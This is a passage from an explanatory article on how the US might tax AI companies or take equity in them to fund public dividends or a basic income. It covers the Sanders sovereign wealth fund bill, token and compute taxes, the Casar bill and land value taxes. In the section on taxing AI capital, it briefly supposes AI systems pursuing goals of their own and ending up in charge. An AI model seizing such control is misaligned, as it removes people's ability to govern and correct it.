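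The clauses on timing also conflict. One delays the tax until the separation is complete, and another makes it due by the 90-day deadline. A company that missed the deadline could argue that it owed nothing yet, because the business to be taxed did not exist.

### Who would vote the shares

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would choose four members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Commissioners could not own AI shares, have worked for a covered company in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years after leaving.

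At each company, the commission would elect as many directors as its shares allow. Their job would be to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit. Other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. This protection goes much further than what directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic ordinarily have.

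If every shareholder votes, a holder of exactly half the votes can block a decision but cannot force one. However, many shareholders in listed companies do not vote. If the owners of 80 percent of the privately held shares voted, the commission would cast 50 of every 90 votes, or 56 percent. It would usually win, so Sanders's bill probably creates the controlling stake that Bearer-Friend and Polcz wanted to avoid.

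The bill also takes half of every class of stock, including shares with special powers. Anthropic would presumably have to issue the Treasury a copy of its founders' special share, and the founders would lose their majority.

### Can the commission be independent?

Under the bill, the president could remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," the same wording as the law protecting members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On June 29, eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down the FTC protection 6–3, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) reports.

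The ruling may not settle the matter for Sanders's commission. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* that the Court dealt only with the FTC, and that the longer-term effect is hard to predict. On the same day, the Court also upheld the independence of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). That decision is relevant because Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, describe the commission as modeled on the Federal Reserve. But Sanders put it inside the Treasury Department and gave it duties that look more like the FTC's, such as protecting workers and competition, so its members would probably lose their protection from removal too.

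In that case a president could fire any commissioner over a vote, and so influence half of the votes in every large American AI company. The bill could therefore give one politician many of the decisions about AI that Sanders wants to take away from a few rich men.

Congress's role in choosing the members is a weak safeguard. When the president's party controls both chambers, its leaders write all the lists. Members serve five-year terms that the bill does not stagger, so most seats could become vacant during one presidency.

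An essay from the Hoover Institution suggests Canada's public pension fund as a better model. An independent process selects its directors for their expertise, and the national government can't change the rules without broad agreement from the provinces. The United States could copy the selection process, but Congress could still rewrite an American fund's rules with an ordinary law. Congress did something similar in the 1930s, when it largely abandoned its plan for a large Social Security reserve within four years of adopting it.

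### Where would the cash come from?

Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million residents. That is far more than OpenAI's 5 percent gift would pay, but only about 3 percent of what American workers earn. The bill also mentions health care, education and housing as uses for the money, and spending on them would reduce the checks.

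According to the sponsor's summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the fund "will distribute" 5 percent of its value each year. The bill only authorizes Congress to appropriate that much, after deducting the fund's running costs, so Congress would have to approve the money every year, as Alaska's legislature does for its dividend.

A harder problem is finding the cash to distribute 5 percent of market value. The bill says that no distribution "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). He answered "We will see what happens" when asked what would happen if the companies remained unprofitable.

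Because the Treasury would own half the shares, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. That is almost as much as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to invest this year. Those four had $62 billion of free cash flow over the past twelve months, and Nvidia made a profit of about $120 billion in its last financial year. If all five paid out all of that, the fund would receive $91 billion, or $266 for each American. Other chip makers would add something, but much of this cash comes from advertising and other businesses that the bill leaves out.

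In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) considers other ways to raise the cash and finds a problem with each. The fund could sell shares, but selling 5 percent of its holding every year would reduce its stake from half of each company to 30 percent after ten years. The fund would also need buyers for $350 billion of stock in the first year, more than four times what Anthropic raised in its record public offering.

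It is unclear whether the fund may sell any of its shares. Sanders said it could not, while Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that it could sell regularly without losing its influence. The bill's wording permits their reading, since it says only that a payment can't force a sale. But the fund would eventually lose that influence if it sold enough to pay everyone $1,000.

The commission could use its votes to make the companies pay dividends instead. The companies would then have to borrow or stop building data centers, and half of the dividends would go to private shareholders. Avi-Yonah's remaining option, collecting more shares every year, would eventually leave the private owners with almost nothing. It would also produce no cash until somebody sold the shares.

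Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest borrowing against the shares. If the government borrowed $350 billion a year at 4.5 percent and let the interest build up, it would owe $4.3 trillion after ten years. A fund still worth $7 trillion could repay that, but if share prices had halved, the debt would exceed the fund by $800 billion. Sanders has promised that Americans "are not going to lose any money" because the government pays nothing for the shares, but that is true only if the government never borrows against them.

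Unless it sold shares or borrowed, the fund could pay out only what the companies distribute, so its payments might not reach the 5 percent ceiling for years.

### How reliable is the $7 trillion?

One advantage of a tax in shares is that officials can collect it without valuing the company, because half of the shares is half of the company at any price. But the permitted payout depends on the company's value, which the Treasury would have to estimate for private companies such as OpenAI. In September, OpenAI's own valuation and its investors' differed by $300 billion, which would change the permitted payout by $7.5 billion a year.

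The tax could also lower the valuations Sanders used for the estimate. Phillip Magness, an economist at the Independent Institute, told The Center Square that current valuations would fall if the bill became law. This is very likely, because investors would expect less profit from companies whose directors could put other goals first. If the companies lost 30 percent of their value, the fund would be worth $4.9 trillion and could pay about $716 a person.

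### What the tax would do to investment

A tax on existing shares can't undo what shareholders have already spent on data centers. It might do little harm to future investment if investors believed it would happen only once, but they might not, since a government that had taken half of one successful industry could take half of the next. The Hoover Institution's essay warns that policies aimed at a single industry may reduce investment and slow innovation, and that the effect could be larger for AI because nearly every other sector can use it.

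The matching rule makes the problem worse because it taxes new investment directly. Suppose the Treasury already owns half of a company worth $1,000. The company sells new shares for $100 and builds a data center worth $100, so it is now worth $1,100. The Treasury gets its matching shares free, so its half is worth $550. The new investors hold shares worth the $100 they paid, which leaves $450 for the earlier private owners, who had $500 before. The earlier owners break even only if the $100 data center adds $200 to the company's value.

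Although Sanders calls this a one-time tax, it would work like a continuing 50 percent tax on money raised by selling shares. If OpenAI sold shares to cover its projected $278 billion shortfall to 2030, its earlier private owners would lose about $139 billion to the Treasury. The company would probably borrow instead, because loans do not require matching shares. But heavy debt is dangerous for a company that owns chips that lose value quickly and that may never make a profit.

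Reinvested profits don't have this problem. The Treasury gives up half of the cash and gets half of whatever the cash buys, so it shares the cost and the gain equally with the other owners. Norway does much the same with oil companies by paying its share of their costs. But few labs have profits to reinvest, and the AI businesses of Google and Meta could no longer use advertising profits after the separation.

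The $200 million threshold would be especially hard on startups. If a startup worth $6 billion sold $201 million of AI services in a year instead of $199 million, its owners could lose $3 billion. Its founders might do better to sell the company for cash to a larger one that had already paid the tax, since a cash purchase creates no new shares to match. The bill is meant to weaken a few powerful companies, but it could therefore help them absorb their rivals. A rate that rose gradually with sales would reduce the founders' incentive to sell their company.

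Magness also expects AI companies to move abroad. The bill includes serious safeguards against existing companies doing so. If a foreign company bought an American one, the United States would normally treat the combined company as American if the American company's old shareholders owned most of it, or if its managers and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income remained in the United States. There is an exception for a company with substantial business in its new home country. These rules would do little about founders who start their companies in London or Toronto, so the gradual loss of new companies is a greater danger than the sudden departure of existing ones.

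Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that their tax would reduce investment and delay some AI development, but they consider this less serious than the harm AI is already doing. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but a slower industry would pay smaller dividends, and he promises that the payments will grow as the companies do.

### The challenge in court

Shareholders would sue. They could argue that the government was taking their property, which the Constitution allows only with fair compensation. If they won, the government would have to buy the shares at their full value, about $7 trillion.

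Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that governments may collect taxes in things other than money. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. They also point out that the new tax only dilutes existing shares and does not confiscate them.

The oyster case helps less than it might seem to, because the Court treated the shells as ordinary articles of commerce. Shares in Google are fairly similar, since anyone can buy or sell them at a known price. But OpenAI's shares do not trade on a public market, and the founders' special share in Anthropic is not an ordinary article of commerce. This bill also does not set the amount of the tax in money, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz themselves say the largest constitutional question is whether the government must do so.

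Shareholders could also argue that it is a direct tax, which Congress must divide among the states by population. A state with a tenth of the country's people would have to supply a tenth of the revenue, however few AI shareholders lived there, which would be unworkable. Sanders tries to avoid this by calling the tax an excise on AI activity. But the amount depends on a company's shares, not on how much AI business it does, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that the tax resembles a property tax in its economic effect. The government might win, but the courts could block the money for years, so it would be an unreliable basis for household income.

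### One owner for every competitor

The fund would own half of every large American lab, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose OpenAI could cut its prices and earn an extra $10 billion by taking customers from Anthropic, which would lose $15 billion. OpenAI's other shareholders would want the price cut, but the fund would gain $5 billion from its share of OpenAI and lose $7.5 billion from its share of Anthropic. An owner of both companies has less reason to let them compete, and customers would pay higher prices as a result.

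American Action Forum objects on these grounds and notes that the law generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors. The commission could appoint different people to each board, but they would all have the same goals. The bill tells the commission to promote fair competition and forbids it to vote its shares in a way that coordinates competitors. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban on coordination. It would be hard to prove that two sets of directors had acted together when they had identical instructions.

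Common ownership could also slow the race to deploy dangerous systems. In Tan's model, labs rush because the winner keeps most of the prize. A fund that owns half of every lab receives half of the prize whoever wins, so it has no reason to hurry. It could ask all the labs to delay a risky model together, but the ban on coordination might forbid this because release timing is part of how labs compete. If the commission could act on only one lab at a time, its caution would mainly help that lab's rivals. An exception for safety decisions, with the votes made public, would make the commission more useful.

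### Owning the companies and regulating them

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier object that a state with large shareholdings will want the companies to grow. If Nvidia's value rose from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's stake in it would double in value, so they expect the fund's managers to support chip sales as eagerly as private investors do. They also think the government would be tempted to remove regulations and suppress competition. They propose instead taxing AI companies for revenue and building public AI models as an alternative to private ones.

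They wrote this ten days before Bernie Sanders published the bill's text, which partly addresses their criticism. The commission has to promote goals besides profit, and its directors may act on those goals without fear of a lawsuit. A commissioner who cared about safety could vote to delay a product even if the share price fell. Schneier remained unconvinced after the bill came out, and told The Center Square that the tech oligarchs would keep control while the government acquired a conflict of interest.

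The bill's answer works better for the commission than for Congress, which writes the laws on AI and could spend the fund's money. If the fund did pay $350 billion a year, a safety law that reduced the companies' value by 10 percent would cut the payments by $35 billion, or about $100 for each American. With OpenAI's 5 percent gift, a similar loss would cost each person less than a dollar. Many voters might still give up $100 for safer technology, but the companies would have a powerful new argument against regulation, and they could make it directly to everyone who received a check.

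The same conflict would affect government purchasing and law enforcement. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted by Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, points out that Washington also buys from AI companies, investigates them and can prosecute them. An agency choosing between a covered company and a cheap model that anyone can download would know that buying from the company earned money for the fund. The government already has a weaker version of this interest because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. With half of the shares as well, the public would receive up to $60.50 of every $100 in profit a covered company made, if the company paid out everything left after tax.

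A large stake would also give the government a stronger financial reason to rescue a collapsing lab. If a $100 billion rescue restored the lab's value to $500 billion, a 50 percent stake would be worth $250 billion, compared with $25 billion for a 5 percent stake. The bill forbids the commission from spending the fund's money on a bailout, but Congress could still use other money.

Avi-Yonah adds that voters would blame the government if a company it half owned did serious harm, but still thinks control is the best reason for public ownership. Avi-Yonah criticizes Bearer-Friend and Polcz for not including a golden share, which would give the government special powers over the companies. Such a share could let the government block a dangerous release without taking half the profits. It would raise no money, so the payments to households would have to come from taxes.

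## Taxes on AI, chips and profits that pay for a basic income

A government can also leave the AI companies in private hands and tax them, as it now taxes workers. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). If machines took over most work, the government would lose much of that revenue just when it needed to start paying people who had lost their wages.

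### How much wages could still raise

Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of a country's output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is labor's share, and ε measures how strongly people respond to the tax. If ε is 0.5, a 1 percent cut in take-home pay leads them to work about 0.5 percent less. The numerator is the total wages available to tax, and the denominator accounts for the work people stop doing as the rate rises.

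| Capital's share of income (α) | Tax rate that raises the most | Most revenue, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% |
| 60% | 83% | 33% |
| 80% | 91% | 18% |
| 95% | 98% | 5% |

US taxes of all kinds raise about 25 percent of output. With ε at 0.5, no wage tax could raise that much once the labor share fell below about 29 percent. This is not an immediate problem, because even the most extreme path to 2030 that Korinek and colleagues describe leaves workers with 45 percent of output. If the economy grew fast enough, revenue could also shrink as a share of output without falling in dollars.

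AI may help the federal budget. Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* reports scenarios by the economists Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, all of which show AI reducing projected federal debt, by 39 to 49 percent of output after three decades. But official forecasts have the debt rising from 101 percent of output to 175 percent by 2056, and the best AI scenario still leaves it near 126 percent. AI growth under today's taxes would therefore leave no spare revenue for a basic income.

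### Consumption first, machines later

Korinek and Lockwood rank the replacements by how much useful activity each would discourage. They put a tax on everything people buy first, as long as humans do most of the consuming. A 25 percent tax added to prices takes a fifth of whatever people spend, whether the money came from wages, dividends or savings. It has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth, so it would still raise money if nobody earned a wage.

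A consumption tax also doesn't reduce the return on saving. If the tax takes 20 percent of what people spend, someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods today, or invest the money at 5 percent and buy $84 worth next year, which is still 5 percent more. A 40 percent tax on investment income would cut that gain to 3 percent. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax the normal return on capital only if evasion or administrative problems limit the consumption tax and inequality is high.

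One proposal is to tax economic rent at high rates, whether it comes from land, radio spectrum, rare earth deposits, unique datasets or monopoly power. A windfall profits tax, which applies only to profits above a set level, is meant to capture this income. But officials could mistake a temporary shortage for a permanent one. A chip maker's huge profits during a shortage may look like pure rent, but they also give rivals a reason to build factories.

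The ranking changes if AI systems absorb most of what the economy produces, because little human consumption would be left to tax. This could happen if the systems pursued goals of their own, or if a few owners already had everything they wanted and reinvested the rest. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest case, the best yearly tax rate on AI capital is 1 − β, where β is the value people place on a benefit next year relative to the same benefit today. If they value next year's benefit at 96 percent of today's, the tax rate is 4 percent.

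The 4 percent tax applies to the capital itself as well as its growth. If AI capital worth $100 grew to $120 in a year, the state would take $4.80 and leave $115.20. The rate is higher if people are less willing to wait for a richer future. Under one standard assumption about that willingness, and with the same 20 percent growth, the tax would be about 11 percent, or $12.70.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that such a tax would mean much if AI systems were in charge, since it is unclear why they would let people collect it. If people were still in charge, Weinzierl sees less difficulty than Korinek and Lockwood. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits, partly because voters would not otherwise accept the economic system as legitimate. That reason would be much stronger if a few people owned the machines that had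 replaced everyone else.

### Where Growiec and colleagues disagree

Growiec and colleagues put much more emphasis on taxing or sharing capital itself. In their model, production needs physical machines and something to direct them (people or AI software), and the scarcer of these two inputs earns most of the income.

Suppose machines start with 40 percent of income and whatever directs them gets 60 percent. In one version of the model (θ = −1, where θ sets how easily one can replace the other), the machines' share rises to 87 percent if software increases tenfold relative to machines, and to 98.5 percent if it increases a hundredfold. By then, a tax on software income would raise almost no revenue. In the early years, though, it might reduce inequality more than a tax on machines, because even fewer people own the AI companies than own the machines.

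| Tax | View of Korinek and Lockwood | View of Growiec and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All consumption | First choice while people do most of the consuming | Works, but less well than a tax aimed at capital |
| Tokens | Useful if only final consumers pay | Helps early, then fades |
| Compute and robots | Fallback now, important if AI absorbs most output | Lasting source for a basic income |
| Windfall profits | High rates on any rent officials can identify | Not examined |

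The forecast for token taxes depends on what is taxed. Growiec and colleagues treat software's income as separate from hardware's, but a customer's bill for tokens covers both. If a lab charges $100 and spends $60 of it on rented computing, a 10 percent tax on the bill raises $10, and it would raise the same amount if computing took a larger share. The revenue would therefore continue even if income shifted to hardware, and would disappear only if customers bought or rented the machines themselves and ran cheap software on them.

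The disagreement over taxing machines is more serious. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave out how people's saving responds to taxes, while Korinek and Lockwood treat that response as the main objection. If investors need 8 percent after tax, a 30 percent tax on the return means a data center must earn 11.4 percent before tax. Investors then cancel every project that would have earned between 8 and 11.4 percent. If chips and robots are what limits growth, as Growiec and colleagues argue, losing those projects slows growth especially sharply.

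The deciding assumption is how much a tax would reduce investment. While hardware is scarce, its owners earn far more than they need to justify investing, so a moderate tax stops few projects. Once supply catches up, the same tax stops more of them. Korinek and Lockwood therefore have the better argument about long-run growth. But their consumption tax collects from rich owners only when they spend. Under a 25 percent consumption tax, an owner who earns $1 billion and spends $10 million would pay $2.5 million, or 0.25 percent of their income. Households need an income now, but the rest of the tax is due only when the owner or an heir spends the money, which may be generations later.

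The two papers' policy proposals are closer than their theories. Korinek and Lockwood allow a tax on capital income when ownership is very unequal, as it is in frontier AI. Both papers also favor giving the public a share in capital, which raises money without taxing new investment. Growiec and colleagues mention another option, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which governments would sell permits to build chips and robots and pay out the proceeds as a citizen's dividend. Companies would have to pay before building, so they would have less opportunity to hide their profits afterwards.

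Korinek and Lockwood's ranking suits AI companies, because it spares their data centers. Brookings, which published the paper, discloses that Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's economic advisory council and says that Anthropic had no input. But many other economists also prefer consumption taxes. Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel* recommends moving toward them whether or not AI transforms the economy.

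### How a token tax would work

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the most detailed case for taxing tokens. They propose a surcharge at the point of sale. At a 10 percent rate, a provider would owe 10 cents for every $1 it billed a customer. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so a lab could not avoid it by moving its servers, and countries without labs could collect it too. Small providers would be exempt.

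Irwin and colleagues follow Korinek and Lockwood in proposing to tax only final consumers. Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* describes the problem this prevents, which is that a tax on business inputs piles up from one stage of production to the next. Suppose a chip maker sells $50 of equipment to a cloud company, which sells $80 of computing to a lab, which sells a $100 service to a bank. A 10 percent tax at every stage collects $23. A company that designed its own chips, ran its own cloud and trained its own models might pay only $10 on the same service. Google does all three, so a tax that piles up this way could strengthen one of the largest companies in the industry.

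But exempting businesses also exempts the companies that use AI to replace their staff. Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to remove the tax advantage of machines over workers. It can't do that if an insurer pays no tax on the model that handles its claims. Taxing business use can protect some jobs, but it does more harm to investment than raising money only from final use.

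AI use is hard to measure for tax purposes. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes an expert who asks how officials could identify one token, or even one robot. The number of tokens in the same sentence varies by model and language. Some models also generate reasoning that the customer never sees. Supporters reply in The American Prospect that AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers.

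Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud company that runs the model check the lab's reports in three steps. It would first try to verify the token count from outside the model. If that failed, it would charge for the average number of tokens such a model uses. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. The first two steps are unsolved research problems, so today the government would need the inspections, which labs would resist to protect their trade secrets.

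Much of this checking seems unnecessary for the proposed tax. If the tax is 10 percent of the bill, officials need only the invoice, as with any sales tax. They would need the token count if the government charged a fixed amount per token, or wanted to tax free services and a company's own internal use.

A fixed charge per token is risky because it becomes a higher tax rate as token prices fall. Token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years, according to The AI Daily Brief. If a million tokens cost $10, a charge of $1 per million is a 10 percent tax. After a 200-fold fall, a million tokens cost 5 cents, and the same charge is 20 times the price.

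A percentage tax avoids that but collects less from each token as prices fall. On Vercel's platform in July, such a tax on OpenAI's models would have raised only about 15 percent more than in June, even though usage nearly doubled. Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a tax on computation partly because they think the tax on the same work would stay the same if a model became more efficient. That would be true of a fixed charge per token, but their own 10 percent surcharge shrinks whenever competition leads companies to pass the savings on to customers.

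Customers can also avoid buying tokens by running an open-weight model on their own machines. Irwin and colleagues suggest monitoring built into the hardware and an international register of advanced chips, but neither exists at the necessary scale. A tax that only American providers paid would also push customers toward foreign ones, so the law would have to apply to customers' purchases wherever the seller was based.

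### The bills in Congress

Taxing machines to make up for lost wages is a fairly old idea. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) traces the current proposals to Bill Gates, who suggested a robot tax in 2017. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gates repeated the call this summer and proposed taxing AI tokens too, arguing that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines."

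The bill closest to that idea is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in August. When unemployment is 5 percent or less, a large AI company would pay 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is greater. The rates would rise with unemployment. Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, that using two measures would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. The token measure would apply only when a company's tokens were worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue, for example because it gave many away.

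A company that runs an open-weight model would pay the tax if it used the model to cut workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. This would be very hard to enforce because tax officials would have to work out why a company had stopped hiring, and the company could usually give another reason.

The bill would use the money to create jobs in areas such as housing construction, child care and elder care, and it does not include a basic income. OpenAI and Anthropic's latest reported annualized sales total about $117 billion. Three percent of that is $3.5 billion, enough to pay for about 58,000 jobs at $60,000 each, or to give every American $10. Other companies would also pay the tax, and the rate would rise with unemployment, even in a recession unrelated to AI.

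A 3 percent tax would save few existing jobs. If software costing $10,000 a year can replace a worker who costs $60,000, the tax adds $300 to the price of the software. The tax would have to be 500 percent to make the two equally expensive. Gordon and Patel point out that any tax on AI high enough to slow adoption also shrinks the tax base, while one low enough to raise steady revenue does little to slow adoption.

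Other proposals would tax data centers. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas to charge data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Electricity is easy to measure, but Salinas expects the tax to raise only $1.76 billion a year, about $5 for each American. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a tax on data center operators' receipts but has not yet set a rate. Kumaresan's *AI Tax Coming?* (2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz has drafted a tax on AI companies' revenue that would rise as revenue grows.

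Taxing computing power has drawn the most opposition. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quotes Korinek and Lockwood, who compare such a tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution." The comparison works well for a tax on chips and data centers, because it would raise the cost of everything made with AI, but it is weaker for a tax on the profits of companies that face little competition.

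Wyden and Senator Mark Warner would also stop data center owners from deducting the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. This would raise money sooner, but it would also tax the normal return on new data centers. Immediate deduction is part of the tax on business cash flow that Korinek and Lockwood describe as a way to tax only rent. But US companies can usually deduct interest on their loans as well, and with both deductions the government can end up subsidizing a data center built with borrowed money. Congress could keep the immediate deduction and end the interest deduction. That would target rent better than Wyden's plan, and it would matter more as the labs and their suppliers borrow more.

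### What a basic income would cost

A modest basic income might pay $12,000 a year for each American adult and $4,000 for each child. A couple with two children would receive $32,000, while a person living alone would receive less than the poverty line of about $16,000. With roughly 269 million adults and 73 million children, the payments would cost about $3.5 trillion a year, or 11 percent of US output of roughly $32 trillion.

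The table shows the tax rate that would raise this amount from each source, on top of existing taxes, if nobody evaded the tax or changed their behavior. The rates are based on consumption being two thirds of output and capital income being 40 percent.

| What the government taxes | Yearly size | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything consumers buy | $21.3 trillion | 16.5% |
| All capital income | $12.8 trillion | 27.5% |
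| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | about $730 billion | about 480% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales | about $117 billion | about 3,000% |
| Data center electricity | 176 billion kilowatt-hours | $20 per kilowatt-hour |

Only the first two could pay for the program. In practice, the rate on capital income would be well above 27.5 percent, because the $12.8 trillion includes the wear on buildings and machines and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Growth in AI would not make the narrow taxes sufficient soon. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic reached the combined $2.79 trillion of revenue in Peterson's demanding case, the program would cost more than that. A 10 percent tax on that revenue would pay each American about $816 a year, and much of the money would come from customers abroad, whose own governments would want to tax the sales.

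A windfall profits tax on Nvidia, today's most profitable AI supplier, would also raise far too little to pay for a basic income. If the government took half of Nvidia's profit above $30 billion, it would collect $45 billion of the company's $120 billion profit, or $132 for each American. Gordon and Patel think other AI companies' windfalls may be years away.

The payment would more than offset the consumption tax for poor people, even though they spend most of what they have. An adult who buys $30,000 of goods a year would pay $4,950 in tax and receive $12,000. Someone living alone would lose money only if they spent more than about $73,000 a year. Much of the $3.5 trillion would therefore go back to the people who paid it, so much less would move from richer to poorer households.

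If wages disappeared, the government would have to replace its existing revenue as well as fund the basic income. Today's taxes and the basic income together come to 36 percent of output. A consumption tax that raised all of it would add 54 percent to prices, so 35 cents of every dollar people spent would go to the government. If capital received 95 percent of all income, a 38 percent tax on that income would raise the same amount. An investor who needed an 8 percent return after tax would then have to earn almost 13 percent before tax.

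Weinzierl expects that consumption taxes could stay fairly low in an economy made rich by AI. If output doubled and the government kept spending the same amount, the 54 percent would fall to 27, but the basic income would be half as large relative to other incomes. Growiec and colleagues would link the basic income to capital income so that it kept up. The payment would then fall when profits did. A 30 percent drop would cut the $12,000 to $8,400 unless the government borrowed or had saved in better years.

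Weinzierl also doubts that a large basic income would help people cope with losing their careers, and would rather subsidize work that people find meaningful, including work that nobody pays for now. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and Juelfs, who find that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when they choose for themselves, such as social contact or political stability. Work may well have such benefits, but if machines could do nearly every job better, the subsidy would have to cover almost the whole wage, and the program would be a basic income that people had to work to receive.

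Trials of basic income have generally found that it has small effects on how much people work and improves their well-being and financial security. No country has adopted a basic income permanently, and Alaska's lasting payment is much smaller than the basic income proposed here.

### A few large taxpayers

Concentration makes some of the work of collecting the tax easier, because a handful of companies sell most frontier AI and cloud companies handle many of the sales. The cloud companies could withhold the tax from what they pay the labs, as employers withhold income tax from wages. But Irwin and colleagues would also rely on cloud companies to audit the labs. Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of Anthropic, which gives them a reason to audit it leniently, so the government would need its own auditors.

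Large companies are also good at postponing taxes. The federal tax on profits is 21 percent, but Ramzanali reports effective rates of 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon. These four and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Suppose a company has $100 of income before deductions and spends $90 on servers. It owes $2.10 in the first year if it can deduct the full $90 immediately, but $17.85 if it has to spread the deduction evenly over six years. As long as the company keeps expanding, it can keep postponing the tax.

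Recovering the whole $75 billion would give each American about $219 a year. Some of that sum is deferred tax, which the government will collect anyway if the companies stop expanding while still profitable.

The owners can postpone their taxes for much longer. Judging by the shares behind their giving pledge, Anthropic's founders have a combined fortune of about $140 billion at the offer price. They owe no tax on the increase in value until they sell, and if they hold the shares until they die, their heirs can sell without paying income tax on that gain. Leddy reports that the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wants Congress to tax such gains as they build up or when they pass to heirs. This would matter more than any token tax, because the industry's owners have so far grown rich from rising share prices and hardly at all from dividends. According to a result Gordon and Patel cite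 from the debt scenarios, federal debt would fall below its present share of output if the government taxed capital gains from AI at ordinary rates.

A company can also move its profits without moving anything else. If a lab transferred its models to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and paid that subsidiary $40 in license fees on every $100 of American sales, a US tax on the lab's profits would not apply to the $40, while a tax on sales would still apply to the full $100. According to Leddy, the Tax Foundation warns that ending the equipment deduction only for American data centers would encourage companies to build the next ones abroad.

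The same few companies have a strong reason to fight such taxes. Casar's 3 percent tax would cost OpenAI about $2 billion a year at its recent sales, so the company could spend hundreds of millions on lobbyists and campaigns and still save money if it defeated the tax. The average American would gain about $10 and has little reason to campaign for it. A general consumption tax doesn't depend on any one company, because the money comes from billions of ordinary purchases. But every voter would see it in the price of groceries, and the owners of the AI companies could put off paying most of their share for as long as they liked.

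## Dividends from land rent and capital accounts for every citizen

A land tax is hard to put off because the owner owes it every year, even if they spend nothing. Followers of Henry George would divide the proceeds equally among citizens. Other plans would give every citizen shares in companies. Both approaches leave companies under private management, so they might appeal to people who distrust public ownership.

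### Why a land tax does not discourage building

Suppose two neighboring plots would each rent for $100,000 a year as bare land. One is empty and the other has a data center on it. An ordinary property tax charges the second owner more for having built something. An 80 percent tax on the land rent charges each owner $80,000 a year, whether or not they build. The owners can't pass the tax on to tenants, because they already charge as much as tenants will pay and the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land.

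Some economists also want to tax electricity. Growiec and colleagues note that a tax would encourage companies to use less of it. But unlike land, electricity can be produced in larger amounts, and a tax gives companies less reason to build more power plants.

The cost of a land tax falls on whoever owns the land when the government announces the tax. If a plot earns $10,000 a year and buyers want a 5 percent return, it sells for $200,000. A yearly tax of 2.5 percent of the land's value, the rate Altman (2021) proposed, lowers the price by a third, to about $133,000. The buyer then pays $3,333 a year in tax and keeps $6,667, which is 5 percent of the new price.

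A family whose $400,000 home includes $200,000 of land would lose about $67,000. If they had a $360,000 mortgage, they would then owe about $27,000 more than the home was worth. Most American households own their home, so opposition would be strong, even though many of these families would get back more in dividends than they paid in tax. A government could instead tax only increases in land value after a certain date. That would spare existing owners and still capture what AI adds to the value of land, but it would raise little at first.

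Valuing the land is less of an obstacle. Local governments already assess property, and Altman would let them continue, but they would have to reassess a whole area if too many sale prices there differed widely from the official values. He accepts that they may be unable to separate the value of land from that of buildings and might have to tax both at a lower rate. That would undo much of the tax's advantage. For a data center worth $1 billion on land worth $10 million, a 2.5 percent tax on the land is $250,000 a year, but a 0.5 percent tax on the land and data center together is about $5 million.

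### How much AI income goes to landowners

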